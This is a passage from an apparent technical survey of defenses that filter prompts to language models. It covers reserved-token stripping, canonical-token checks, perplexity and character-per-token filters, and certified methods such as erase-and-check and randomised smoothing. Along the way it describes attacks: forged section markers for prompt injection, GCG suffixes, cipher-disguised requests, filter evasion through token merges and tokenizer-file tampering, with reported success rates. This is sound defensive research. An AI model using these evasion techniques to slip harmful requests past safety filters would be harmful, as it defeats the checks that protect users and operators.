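1. The score changes by at most Ls between x and y, so f(x) ≥ τ − Ls.
2. D leaves x unchanged, so D(y) is at most Ks away from x.
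3. The score of D(y) is therefore at least f(x) − LKs, which gives f(D(y)) ≥ τ − L(K + 1)s.

This holds on finite sets and doesn't use connectedness. As s approaches 0 with L and K fixed, the right-hand side approaches τ, and we recover the theorem's conclusion that some input keeps a score of at least τ.

For the images above, s is 1/255 if we measure distance by the largest change in any value. With L = 2 and K = 3, the bound is about τ − 0.03, so the defense can make y safe, but only by a narrow margin. For text, let s be one token edit, and suppose a single edit can change the score by 0.6. With K = 1, the bound is τ − 1.2, which is no restriction if scores run from 0 to 1.

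L and K in this example are made up, and a real image model may have a much larger L, which would weaken the bound. But a large L also means that a tiny change to an image can greatly change the score, which makes adversarial images possible.

Wide spacing between tokens can help a defender, because a rule can accept one token and reject its nearest neighbour with no intermediate cases to decide. But spacing doesn't limit what an attacker can write. *AdversariaLLM* points out that research on images usually restricts attacks to small changes, whereas text has no natural limit of this kind because attackers can typically write almost anything. An attack on a text service therefore doesn't have to be close to a harmless prompt.

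The table compares the main interfaces by the size of the smallest step and by who can use them.

| Interface | Unit of input | Spacing | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Character | One character edit, which may change several tokens | Any user |
| Text to a byte-level model | One of 256 bytes | One byte | Any user |
| Token numbers | Token | One token; in BERT-tiny, a median of 0.106 to the nearest embedding | People who run the model, and users of services that accept token numbers |
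| Images | Colour value with 256 levels | 1/255 of the range | Any user of a service that accepts images |
| Sound | 16-bit sample | About 1/65,000 of the range | Any user of a service that accepts audio |
| Embeddings | Coordinate of a vector | The precision of the number format, less than 1% of the value in common 16-bit formats | People who run the model, and users of servers that enable the option |
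| Hidden vectors fed back as input | Coordinate of a vector | Same as for embeddings | No user directly, only through the prompt |

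## What exact filters on characters and tokens guarantee

Text and token sequences consist of separate symbols, so a program can check some rules about them without error. An exact filter applies a rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time, may change its state after each symbol, and accepts or rejects the sequence according to its final state. To reject every sequence that contains the toy system's reserved token 15, an automaton needs only two states, "not seen so far" and "seen". It gives the right answer for every possible sequence, including those nobody has tried.

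Learned classifiers and filters that look for statistically unusual text, such as perplexity filters, can't provide this certainty. But the automaton only checks whether token 15 occurs in a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A harmful request in ordinary words may pass every filter described below.

### Keeping reserved tokens out of outside text

Many applications combine a trusted instruction with text from elsewhere, such as a request for a summary followed by the email to summarise. If the email contains the string of a reserved token, the model may receive a marker that appears to end the email and start a new instruction.

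*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) prevents this with a front end that receives the instruction and the outside data separately. The front end joins them with five reserved tokens, three for the words that name the sections and two for the punctuation around them. Before joining them, it deletes from the data every string that the tokenizer would turn into one of these tokens. It also deletes pairs of hash marks, because they worked fairly well as a substitute for the real marker in the paper's tests.

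The front end repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing, because deleting a forbidden string can create a new one. For example, if the forbidden string is `abc` and the data contain `aabcbc`, removing the `abc` in the middle joins the remaining letters into another `abc`. Every pass that changes something shortens the text, so the loop must end, and when it ends no forbidden string is left.

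Some production tokenizers have a setting for the same purpose. By default, OpenAI's library tiktoken raises an error if a text contains the string of a reserved token. Developers can instead have it treat such strings as plain text, which turns GPT-2's end-of-text marker into seven ordinary tokens. They can also let the string become the reserved token, but then outside text can produce control tokens. The plain-text setting keeps the whole text, so users can still discuss the markers, whereas deleting every pair of hash marks damages many Markdown headings and code comments.

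Blocking a list of forbidden strings may not keep every reserved token out of a prompt. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open model for code, lacked one byte, and that the tokenizer replaced this byte with the end-of-text token wherever it occurred. A filter that searches the text for the end-of-text string would miss this, but one that checks the token IDs after tokenization would catch it.

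### Why the model may ignore a genuine marker

A marker that outsiders can't forge reliably shows where the outside data begin, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in those data. A reserved token has a row in the embedding table like any other token, and its effect on the model's behaviour depends on training.

In the StruQ experiments, injections that copied the application's section markers exactly succeeded 96% of the time on an ordinary Llama-7B model. Copies with different capitals, spacing, punctuation or wording, which the front end doesn't filter out, still succeeded 61% to 92% of the time. A longer list of forbidden strings would remove some of these variants, but there are too many ways to imitate a marker for any list to be complete.

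Chen and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the model. They left half of their training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a stray instruction to every example that came with data, and the correct answer did not follow that instruction. With this training and the filter, attacks using exact copies of the markers never succeeded on Llama or Mistral, and those using altered copies succeeded at most 1% of the time. Both models remained about as useful as before. On a standard comparison of answers, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%.

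Stronger attacks still worked. An attack in which a second language model kept rewriting the injection succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral, and the token search GCG succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. The filter kept reserved tokens out of the data in all of these cases. The attacks succeeded because the model followed instructions on the data side of a genuine marker.

StruQ also doesn't address jailbreaks, because they place harmful requests where instructions belong. It suits programs that can keep instructions and data apart, but not open-ended chat, where users would have to label each part of their own messages. The instruction hierarchy, a later scheme that OpenAI deployed in GPT-4o mini, extends the separation to system messages, user messages and tool outputs.

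Reserved tokens can also serve as a defense. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, added five new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained only their vectors, about 20,000 numbers. An operator can put the five tokens before the prompt for protection, or leave them out to get the original model. The trained vectors don't have to match any piece of text, so the operator can use parts of the vector space that users who can only submit text can't reach.

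On a benchmark of more than 31,000 samples, hand-written injections succeeded against the protected models an average of 0.24% of the time across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They succeeded more than 11% of the time against three other defenses that also leave the model unchanged. The five tokens reduced the success rate of attacks that search for effective tokens from 95.2% to 48.8%. Training can therefore give a reserved token a strong influence on the model, but it doesn't guarantee that influence.

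### Canonical form and the round-trip check

Someone who can submit token numbers can send unusual input without using reserved tokens. Since `lower` has nine spellings in the toy vocabulary, a text of 20 such words has 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible token sequences, only one of which is canonical. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that language models still perform well on ordinary tasks when given non-canonical sequences. Such sequences can also weaken the effect of safety training, so operators have a reason to reject them.

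The usual round-trip test decodes a sequence to text, encodes the text again, and compares the result with the original sequence. The letter-by-letter sequence [3, 5, 9, 1, 6, 10] decodes to `lower`, which encodes to [13, 14], so the test rejects the original sequence. [13, 14] comes back unchanged and passes. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that, in general, a sequence passes exactly when some text encodes to it.

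They also prove that, for plain byte-pair encoding, it is enough to look at neighbouring tokens. A sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbours in it is canonical. The toy tokenizer has 15 ordinary tokens and therefore 225 ordered pairs. If we treat the end-of-word mark as an ordinary symbol, only four of them fail:

- `l` followed by `o` (3, 5), which merge into `lo`
- `lo` followed by `w` (12, 9), which merge into `low`
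- `r` followed by `·` (6, 10), which merge into `r·`
- `e` followed by `r·` (1, 11), which merge into `er·`

Each of the eight non-canonical spellings of `lower` contains at least one of these pairs. An automaton for the test needs five states to record whether the last token was `l`, `lo`, `r`, `e` or something else, and a sixth for rejection. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe, 2024) shows how to build such an automaton for any merge table in which the rules that produce a piece come before the rules that use it. The method starts with an automaton for single characters and modifies it for one merge rule at a time. The possible uses named in the paper include safety filters and the validation of token sequences.

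A table of all pairs would be very large for a real vocabulary, with about 63 billion entries for the largest K2-Horizon model. Vieira and colleagues found such tables impractical and instead developed a fast way to test each pair when it occurs.

The pair test assumes that every token in the vocabulary is the canonical form of its own text. It also leaves out how real tokenizers split text into words before merging, which can depend on context. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the possessive `'s` together after "OpenAI", but after "OpenAI Inc." it groups the apostrophe with the full stop and leaves the `s` separate. The full round trip handles such cases correctly because it runs the real tokenizer.

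The round-trip test can wrongly reject a canonical sequence if it decodes each token to text separately. An emoji can take four bytes, which a tokenizer may split between two tokens. Decoding those tokens separately produces incomplete characters, which popular libraries silently drop or replace. The resulting text encodes to different tokens, so the test rejects the sequence. Vieira and colleagues avoid this by comparing bytes instead of characters.

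A text-only interface needs no such test, because the server encodes the user's text itself. Decoding the resulting tokens gives back that text, or its normalised form, and encoding it again gives the same tokens. Anyone who can only send text therefore cannot use this channel.

The test doesn't replace the filter for reserved tokens. If the tokenizer recognises marker strings, token 15 decodes to its string and encodes back to 15, so it passes. The test can also reject a harmless conversation, because models sometimes generate non-canonical sequences. For one passage about a British actor, GPT-2 gave the canonical sequence only 2.7% of the probability it gave the text as a whole, and three other sequences were more likely. A server can avoid this problem by decoding each of the model's answers and re-encoding the text before the next turn.

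### Merges across segment boundaries

The round-trip check has to cover the whole prompt, because tokens may merge across the boundary between two segments, such as a fixed instruction and a document.

An application's fixed text might end in `lo` and be followed directly by the outside text `wer`. Encoded separately, `lo` gives [12] and `wer` gives [9, 14], and both pass the round-trip check. Joined, they give [12, 9, 14], which no text produces, because the tokenizer encodes `lower` as [13, 14]. The pair test locates the error at (12, 9), one of the four forbidden pairs. This is the only pair the separate checks do not cover, because it spans the boundary between the two texts.

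For plain byte-pair encoding, checking segments separately can accept an unreachable sequence but never rejects a reachable one, because every stretch of a canonical sequence is itself canonical. In the runs that *AdversariaLLM* examined, the separate check rejected 54.7% of the candidate prompts from a token search and the check on the whole conversation rejected 56.4%, so more than half of the candidates could not be sent as text.

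Boundary merges can also defeat a filter. If an operator bans token 13 but checks only the outside text, the filter may accept tokens 9 and 14, while the model receives 13 and 14 after the merge. The simplest remedy is to check the sequence that the model will receive. It also helps to put reserved tokens directly on both sides of the outside text, because they take part in no merge rule. If the template leaves a space or a line break between a reserved token and the text, that character may still merge with the text.

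### Unreachable and under-trained tokens

Some tokens in a vocabulary never occur in the encoding of any text. Land and Bartolo call them unreachable and find them by decoding each token on its own and checking whether the resulting text encodes back to the same token. The vocabulary of Cohere's Command R models, for example, contained more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that were unreachable. Banning unreachable tokens affects only services that accept token IDs as input, because prompts submitted as text never contain them.

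Under-trained tokens are a different problem, because ordinary text can contain them. They entered the vocabulary when the tokenizer was built but hardly ever appeared in the model's training data, so the model's response to them can be erratic. They typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. An exact filter can guarantee that the model never receives a token on a given list, but the list of under-trained tokens is an estimate.

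To make such lists, Land and Bartolo looked for tokens whose vectors resemble those of tokens known to be unused, or whose vectors have stayed close to zero. They took the most suspicious 2% and tested whether the model could repeat each one. They counted a token as under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. For OLMo, whose training data are public, this procedure found 175 under-trained tokens. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens found 191, so the shortlist missed about 8%.

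The lists also differ between models with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo tested 5,117 tokens for each Gemma model and found that 3,161 were under-trained in the 2-billion-parameter version and 800 in the 7-billion-parameter version. An operator who changes the model therefore needs a new list.

Banning these tokens affects some languages more than others. In Llama 2, most of them come from long non-English words. Qwen's include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that normal text never uses, and one model with a Japanese vocabulary has an under-trained fragment of Waseda University's name. Most users would rarely notice the ban because the tokens are rare in training data, but someone whose name or subject contains one would notice it whenever that name or subject came up.

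The software could split a banned token into smaller pieces instead of rejecting the prompt. If token 13 were banned, `lower` would become [12, 9, 14]. This loses no text, but it gives the model a non-canonical sequence, which the round-trip check is supposed to exclude. The operator would have to relax either the ban or the round-trip check, or train the model on the new way of splitting.

### Unicode normalisation

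After NFC, the two spellings of é are the same string, so a filter can't accept one and reject the other. A stricter form, NFKC, also replaces full-width letters and ligatures with ordinary ones. This can change the meaning of a text, as when x² becomes x2. Neither form merges letters that look alike but come from different alphabets, such as the Latin a and the Cyrillic а.

The filter should run after normalisation. If it bans the string `low` and the software applies NFKC afterwards, the same word in full-width letters passes the filter and then becomes `low`. But a filter that deletes characters can undo the normalisation. For example, if it removes a character between an e and a separate accent, the two end up adjacent but not combined into é. A filter that rejects the whole prompt doesn't have this problem.

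Joining two texts can also undo normalisation. Each text may be in NFC, but if the first ends in e and the second begins with a combining accent, the joined text is not. As with boundary merges, the software has to normalise the assembled prompt.

### Whitelists and length limits

A character whitelist accepts a prompt only if every character in it is on an approved list. If the list leaves out invisible characters, unusual control characters and look-alikes from other alphabets, the whitelist guarantees that the model receives none of them.

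The shorter the whitelist, the more ordinary text it rejects. A whitelist of the 95 printable ASCII characters, the basic set for English text, allows fewer than one in 1,500 of the characters Unicode defines. It excludes Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Russian entirely. It also rejects names such as José and Nidhögg, most mathematical symbols and many texts with typographic quotation marks. A whitelist of only letters, digits and sentence punctuation would also reject almost all computer code, which needs braces, equals signs and underscores.

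A whitelist that removes only unusual control characters has much smaller drawbacks, but its benefit may be small too. In the StruQ tests, injections with a run of characters that imitate deletion succeeded 3% of the time on the undefended Llama model and 1% on Mistral. Plain injections succeeded slightly more often, at 6% and 5%.

A whitelist can also apply to tokens. Rakuten 7B, a Japanese model based on Mistral, has a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens, compared with Mistral's 32,000. A whitelist of Mistral's original tokens would exclude the 16,000 tokens added to encode Japanese efficiently. The text those tokens encode could still pass the filter as smaller tokens, but only as a non-canonical sequence.

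A filter that allows only the 26 lower-case letters and the space still permits 27⁴³⁵ texts of 435 characters, a number with 623 digits. The readable ones include requests on almost any subject.

Length limits guarantee that the prompt space is finite and limit the computation needed to process a prompt. The software has to count tokens, and it has to do so after normalization and conversion to canonical form. A limit of n characters only implies a limit of 4n tokens for a byte-level tokenizer, since one character can take up to four bytes. NFKC normalization can lengthen the text before it is tokenized, and one Arabic ligature expands to 18 characters. Converting a token sequence to canonical form can also add tokens. In one example from Vieira and colleagues, two GPT-2 tokens that spell "Thinging" become three.

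### The filter must see what the model sees

All these guarantees hold only if the filter examines the token sequence the model will read, after the software has normalised the text, joined the segments and added the template. The filter may exempt the template's own markers at their fixed positions, but nowhere else.

Filters often fail this condition because they use a different tokenizer. Attackers have misled safety classifiers that split text differently from the model they were protecting. An exact filter can have the same weakness if it takes its list of reserved strings from the tokenizer file alone. With one small Qwen model, it would miss seven reserved strings that are in a separate configuration file.

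Even the same tokenizer file doesn't always give the same tokens. Land and Bartolo traced some odd results for OLMo partly to a change in a new version of the software library that reads the file. The developer of the Yi models advised against the faster of two tokenizer implementations. So it is safest for the filter to receive the token numbers from the server rather than recompute them.

The guarantee also requires that the tokenizer file be the original one. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* notes that this file is usually plain text, so it is much easier to edit than the model's weights. Someone with write access to the file, or to the folder where the software keeps a copy, can change which number belongs to which piece of text. In NVIDIA's example, a user types an instruction to deny access, and the model receives an instruction to allow it.

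The article says that a tokenizer should be a bijection, a one-to-one correspondence between strings and numbers. This is sensible for the vocabulary, where each piece should have its own number, but it can't hold between texts and token sequences, because nine sequences spell `lower`.

A one-to-one vocabulary isn't enough either. If the numbers of `low` and `n` are swapped throughout the toy tokenizer, `lower` encodes to [4, 14] and decodes to `lower` again. The round-trip check passes, but the model's weights haven't changed, so it processes these numbers as `n` and `er·`. Only comparing the file with a trusted copy would reveal the swap. NVIDIA recommends recording the tokenizer's version, verifying the file at run time, and logging token numbers as well as text. Run-time verification matters because an attacker may redirect the program to another copy after an earlier check.

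| Rule | Guarantee | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Delete reserved strings, or encode them as plain text | Outside text never becomes a control token | A complete list of strings; repeated deletion; no other route to a reserved token |
| Round-trip check | The model reads only sequences that some text produces | Comparison of bytes; a check of the whole prompt |
| Ban on listed tokens | The model never reads a token on the list | A list for this particular model; a check after the segments are joined |
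| Unicode normalisation | Equivalent spellings reach the model as the same string | Normalisation of the assembled prompt, before the other checks |
| Character whitelist | The model receives only approved characters | A check after normalisation |
| Length limit | The prompt has at most a fixed number of tokens | A count after normalisation and with the template included |
| Verification of the tokenizer file | Each number stands for the same piece of text as in training | A trusted reference copy; a check at run time; the same software version |

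## Statistical filters and certificates against a bounded number of edits

An exact filter can prove that a prompt contains no reserved token, but it accepts a harmful request written in ordinary words. Other filters estimate whether a prompt is an attack, and their designers make two very different kinds of claim about them.

A detection rate is the share of attacks that a filter caught in a test. A filter that catches 355 of 359 attacks has a rate of about 99% on that sample, but the rate may be much lower for other kinds of attack. A certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the filter's decision. This includes edits that nobody has tried and edits by an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works.

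### Perplexity filters

Token searches such as GCG often produce a suffix of gibberish, which the attacker adds to a harmful request. A perplexity filter detects such text by its low probability. It uses a language model to compute the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a prompt x of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t)·Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)),

and the filter rejects the prompt if this number exceeds a threshold.

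Suppose a small model gives the toy token `low` a probability of 0.1 and `er·` after it a probability of 0.4. The perplexity of `lower` is then 1/√(0.1 × 0.4) = 5. A third token with a probability of 0.0001 raises it to 63. But after twenty ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, the same token only raises the perplexity from 5 to about 7, because the formula averages over the whole prompt. A windowed filter avoids this dilution by cutting the prompt into short pieces and rejecting it if any piece's perplexity is too high.

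Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts from a GCG search and about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts, especially short ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English, scored ten times higher than the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test, but none of the 23 that people had written.

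Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). The windowed filter caught every GCG attack, and the plain one missed 1% on a single model. The plain filter wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average and the windowed one 9%, with a maximum of 16%. Jain and colleagues consider this rate too high for a filter that discards what it flags, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

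The filter's threshold is the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The filter therefore accepts every AdvBench request by design, as long as no one has added a suffix.

### Counting characters per token

The tokenizer offers a cheaper measure of unusual text. Byte-pair encoding creates long tokens only for strings that are common in its training text, so a text in cipher breaks into many short ones. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, compute

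CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

and reject a prompt if the result is too low. In the toy tokenizer, `lower` has five letters in two tokens, which gives 2.5. Written backwards, `rewol` allows no merges and takes six tokens, including the end-of-word mark, so its CPT is about 0.83. In a real example with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 613 characters of an English speech take 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places in the alphabet, the same speech takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92.

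The test data were 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and five disguised versions of each prompt: shifted letters, digits in place of letters, reversed text, binary code, and Base64, which writes arbitrary data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Depending on the tokenizer, the filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of all these prompts correctly. Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, but this should matter little because each threshold is a single number chosen using about 120,000 prompts.

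They don't state a false-positive rate, but their accuracy figures put an upper bound on it. With Gemma 3's tokenizer, the filter was wrong on 0.6% of a set that was half ordinary prompts and half Base64. Even if every error were a false alarm, that would be 1.2% of the ordinary prompts. For Llama 3.2, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.4%. Even at that rate, false alarms could outnumber attacks. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are attacks in cipher, a false-positive rate of 0.4% produces about 4,000 false alarms.

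Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so Zychlinski and Kainan first use GPT-2's tokenizer to recognise such scripts. They don't address disguised text in those scripts. For prompts that mix plain and disguised text, they propose sliding windows of five tokens, which they illustrate with an example but don't test at scale.

The count is exact, so the filter can guarantee that every accepted prompt averages at least 2.92 characters per token, but the connection between that average and attacks is statistical.

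### Fluent text and attackers who know the filter

Both scores measure how unusual a text looks. A harmful request in good English has common words in a common order, so its perplexity is low and its tokens are long. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three GPT-2 perplexities that make the point:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
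| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The best single threshold Alon and Kamfonas found was 997. It accepts the first two sentences, which have opposite meanings, and rejects the third, which is the first sentence with a typo.

Attackers can also aim for low perplexity. When Jain and colleagues adapted the attack to the filter, it could almost always pass the plain filter, but it passed the windowed one only 17% to 32% of the time, depending on suffix length. They concluded that it was hard to produce text that was both fluent and effective with the search methods of the time. A year later, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reported an adapted attack whose prompts had much lower perplexity than natural ones, so a filter that rejects high perplexity would block the natural prompts first. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat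 Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar results from more recent tests. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text but poorly against one that produces readable text.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for a sudden change within the prompt instead of a high average. It measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, compares this with a baseline from the system prompt, and raises an alarm when the accumulated excess is large enough. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it on 1,012 attacks from five search methods and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen with perplexity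 in mind. It did better than the best windowed filter on all six models. On LLaMA-2-7B, its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.82. If both errors were equally common, it missed about 182 attacks and flagged about 182 harmless prompts. All five search methods are older than the detector, so these figures don't measure how well it would do against an attacker who knows about it.

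### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start from any classifier that flags prompts as harmful. Their erase-and-check procedure runs the classifier on the whole prompt, then on what remains after erasing the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last d. If the classifier flags any of these sequences, the procedure rejects the prompt.

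Suppose the classifier flags a harmful prompt P. Then erase-and-check rejects P with any suffix of up to d tokens:

1. Let the suffix have j tokens, where j is at most d.
2. One of the sequences that the procedure checks is the received prompt without its last j tokens, which is exactly P.
3. The classifier flags P, and one flag is enough.

For d = 20 this takes 21 checks. With a vocabulary the size of K2-Horizon's, these checks cover about 10¹⁰⁸ possible suffixes. If the classifier is randomized and flags P with probability 0.92, the procedure rejects P followed by any such suffix with probability at least 0.92.

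The proof assumes that adding the suffix leaves the tokens of P unchanged, but characters from P and the suffix can merge into one token. In the toy tokenizer, if P is `lo` and the suffix is `wer`, erasing tokens from the end leaves `low` and then nothing, but never `lo`. Erasing characters instead of tokens avoids this problem, and the same proof then covers any suffix of up to d characters. At 4.35 characters per token, 20 tokens correspond to 87 characters, which require 88 checks.

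Attackers can also put tokens elsewhere in the prompt. To cover one inserted block, the procedure has to erase every block of up to d neighbouring tokens. To cover scattered tokens, it has to erase every subset of up to d tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, the number of checks is:

| What the attacker may add | d = 3 | d = 6 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suffix | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 298 | 586 | 1,811 |
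| Scattered tokens | 166,751 | 1.27 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Every check can also raise a false alarm. If the classifier had a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless sequence, independently of the others, 21 checks would reject 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks would reject 84%. Real errors are less independent because the sequences overlap.

Kumar and colleagues tested two classifiers, both now old. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests, and DistilBERT, a small model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. Because of the proof, these detection rates are also certified against suffixes. With suffix erasure, the procedure accepted about 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT still accepted 98.3% when the procedure erased blocks of up to 30 tokens anywhere in the prompt, partly because its training included fragments of harmless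 prompts. When the procedure erased scattered tokens, the time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds without erasure to 28 seconds with up to six erased tokens, although the prompts averaged only about 15 tokens.

The certified rates are estimates from a sample. A classifier that flags 120 out of 120 requests could still miss up to about 2.5% of similar ones, by the usual 95% confidence limit. The proof guarantees that a suffix within the limit can't lower the rate. Without erasure, the same DistilBERT classifier flagged none of the harmful requests once a search had added 20 tokens to each. Checking a random 30% of the shortened sequences brought detection back above 90%, but that figure is a measured detection rate rather than a certified one, because the random selection may leave out P.

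Some false alarms follow from the certificate itself, because a filter that is guaranteed to reject every continuation of a flagged text must also reject the harmless ones. Suppose someone asks, "How to steal a car is the title of a film. Who directed it?" If the classifier flags the first five words, erase-and-check must reject the whole question, since the rest is a suffix of fewer than 20 tokens.

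### Random deletion

Another approach, randomised smoothing, runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes a vote. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, alter the copies by deleting each symbol with probability p. Let μ be the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer on a random copy, and let ν be the share of votes that this answer needs, normally 1/2 when there are two answers. No combination of up to

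r = ⌊log(1 + ν − μ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions and replacements can then change the result of the vote. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With μ = 0.99 and ν = 0.5, the certificate covers 6 edits for p = 0.9 and 66 edits for p = 0.99.

Huang and colleagues derive the formula from the longest sequence that two inputs have in common, but a shorter argument also works:

1. Let x′ be an input that is r edits away from x. Make the same random choice, delete or keep, for each symbol that x and x′ share, and one choice for each edited place.
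2. With probability pʳ, all the edited places disappear. The two copies are then identical, so the classifier gives them the same answer.
3. The probability of the winning answer can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, from μ to μ − 1 + pʳ.
4. The answer still wins if μ − 1 + pʳ is at least ν. Solving for r gives the formula.

The proof holds for any classifier and any attack within the edit limit. In practice, the software has to estimate μ from a sample of copies, so the certificate holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%, and the procedure abstains when the vote is too close.

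Huang and colleagues applied the method to malware detection, where it achieved a certified accuracy of 91% against 128 edited bytes, with about a thousand classifier runs per file. Checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸ runs.

That limit would be hard to reach for prompts. With ν = 1/2, even a unanimous vote certifies 128 edits only if p is at least 0.9946, which leaves the classifier about half a percent of the input. A program of a million bytes would have about 5,400 bytes left, but a 100-token prompt would have half a token on average. With p = 0.9, about ten of the prompt's tokens remain, and the certificate covers at most six edits.

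Erase-and-check can certify against longer suffixes than majority voting because it needs only one copy to be flagged. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened sequences could certify against a suffix of at most d/2 tokens, or 10 instead of 20. Accepting a single flag causes more false alarms, but an attacker has little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

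### Random substitution

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) replaces random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. The defense relies on the paper's finding that small character changes often break automatically generated attacks.

Its certificate needs an assumption about the attack, called k-instability: the attack succeeds if fewer than k characters of its suffix change and fails if k or more do. The proof, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints, has two steps. First, the probability α that the attack fails on one copy equals the probability that at least k of the random changes fall in the suffix. Second, with N independent copies, the attack fails on at least half of them with probability

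Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* and found that it rarely holds. An attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. For GCG attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they fit the success rate with the curve 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed. The curve gives about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

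In their example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters at random, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The probability that at least six of the changes fall in the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.929. Three copies then stop the attack with 98.6% probability, and the ten copies that Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend stop it with 99.998% probability.

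The last figure is too optimistic if ε is an average. The formula is valid only if ε holds for the particular suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate it from success rates over many attacks. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the other 95% survive none. The average is still 5%, but the surviving suffixes work on every copy, so the defense fails against 5% of attacks however many copies it uses.

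Their certificate also assumes an attacker who can't adapt the suffix to the random copies, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. PAIR, an attack that rewords the request, needs a higher k for the same ε. The formula is proven, but here it depends on a measured rate that may not hold for a new attack.

*CluCERT* (2025) also uses smoothing, but it first removes tokens that contribute little to the meaning, then certifies robustness to a certain number of edits to the shortened text. An attacker edits the original text, however, and unless the removal step is stable, one edit there could change which tokens remain and so count as several edits to the shortened text.

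### What the proofs use and what they certify

Smoothing began with images, where the noise is a small random number added to every colour value and the certificate covers changes within a certain distance. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that such noise is ill-defined for tokens. Token numbers are integers, so adding a fraction to one does not produce another token.

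The proofs for text use this discreteness. Erase-and-check works because the attacker adds a whole number of tokens, so a finite list of erasures contains one that restores P exactly. Random deletion works because removing an edited token removes the whole edit. If an attacker could instead shift every vector of the prompt slightly, no erasure would restore P, and random deletion would have no unedited tokens to keep.

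Discreteness also limits how large a certificate can be. A filter that rejects "How do I steal a car?" and accepts "How do I steam a car?" can't certify either decision against a single edit. More generally, if a filter accepts one prompt and rejects another, the numbers of edits it can certify for them must add up to less than the distance between them. Concentration of measure implies a similar limit for random prompts. A filter that accepts 1% of 1,000-token prompts can certify hardly any of its rejections against 96 token replacements.

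All these certificates guarantee that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. A filter that accepts every prompt has a perfect certificate, because no edit changes its answer. Llama 2 missed 8% of the harmful requests in the erase-and-check test, and the theorem guarantees nothing for those. With random deletion, a filter can even certify a mistake. If it accepts a harmful prompt by a clear majority, it provably accepts every variant within the certified number of edits.

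## What token filters cannot decide, and what a closed list of prompts makes checkable

A harmful request in ordinary words can pass every check on characters and tokens, and whether the same words are harmful can depend on the situation. For example, an email stating that the department head has approved a refund is routine if the approval exists and fraudulent otherwise.

### What a list of 1,000 words still allows

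Suppose an operator permits only 1,000 common words. Each position in a prompt then has 1,000 options, so the number of 20-word prompts is

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰.

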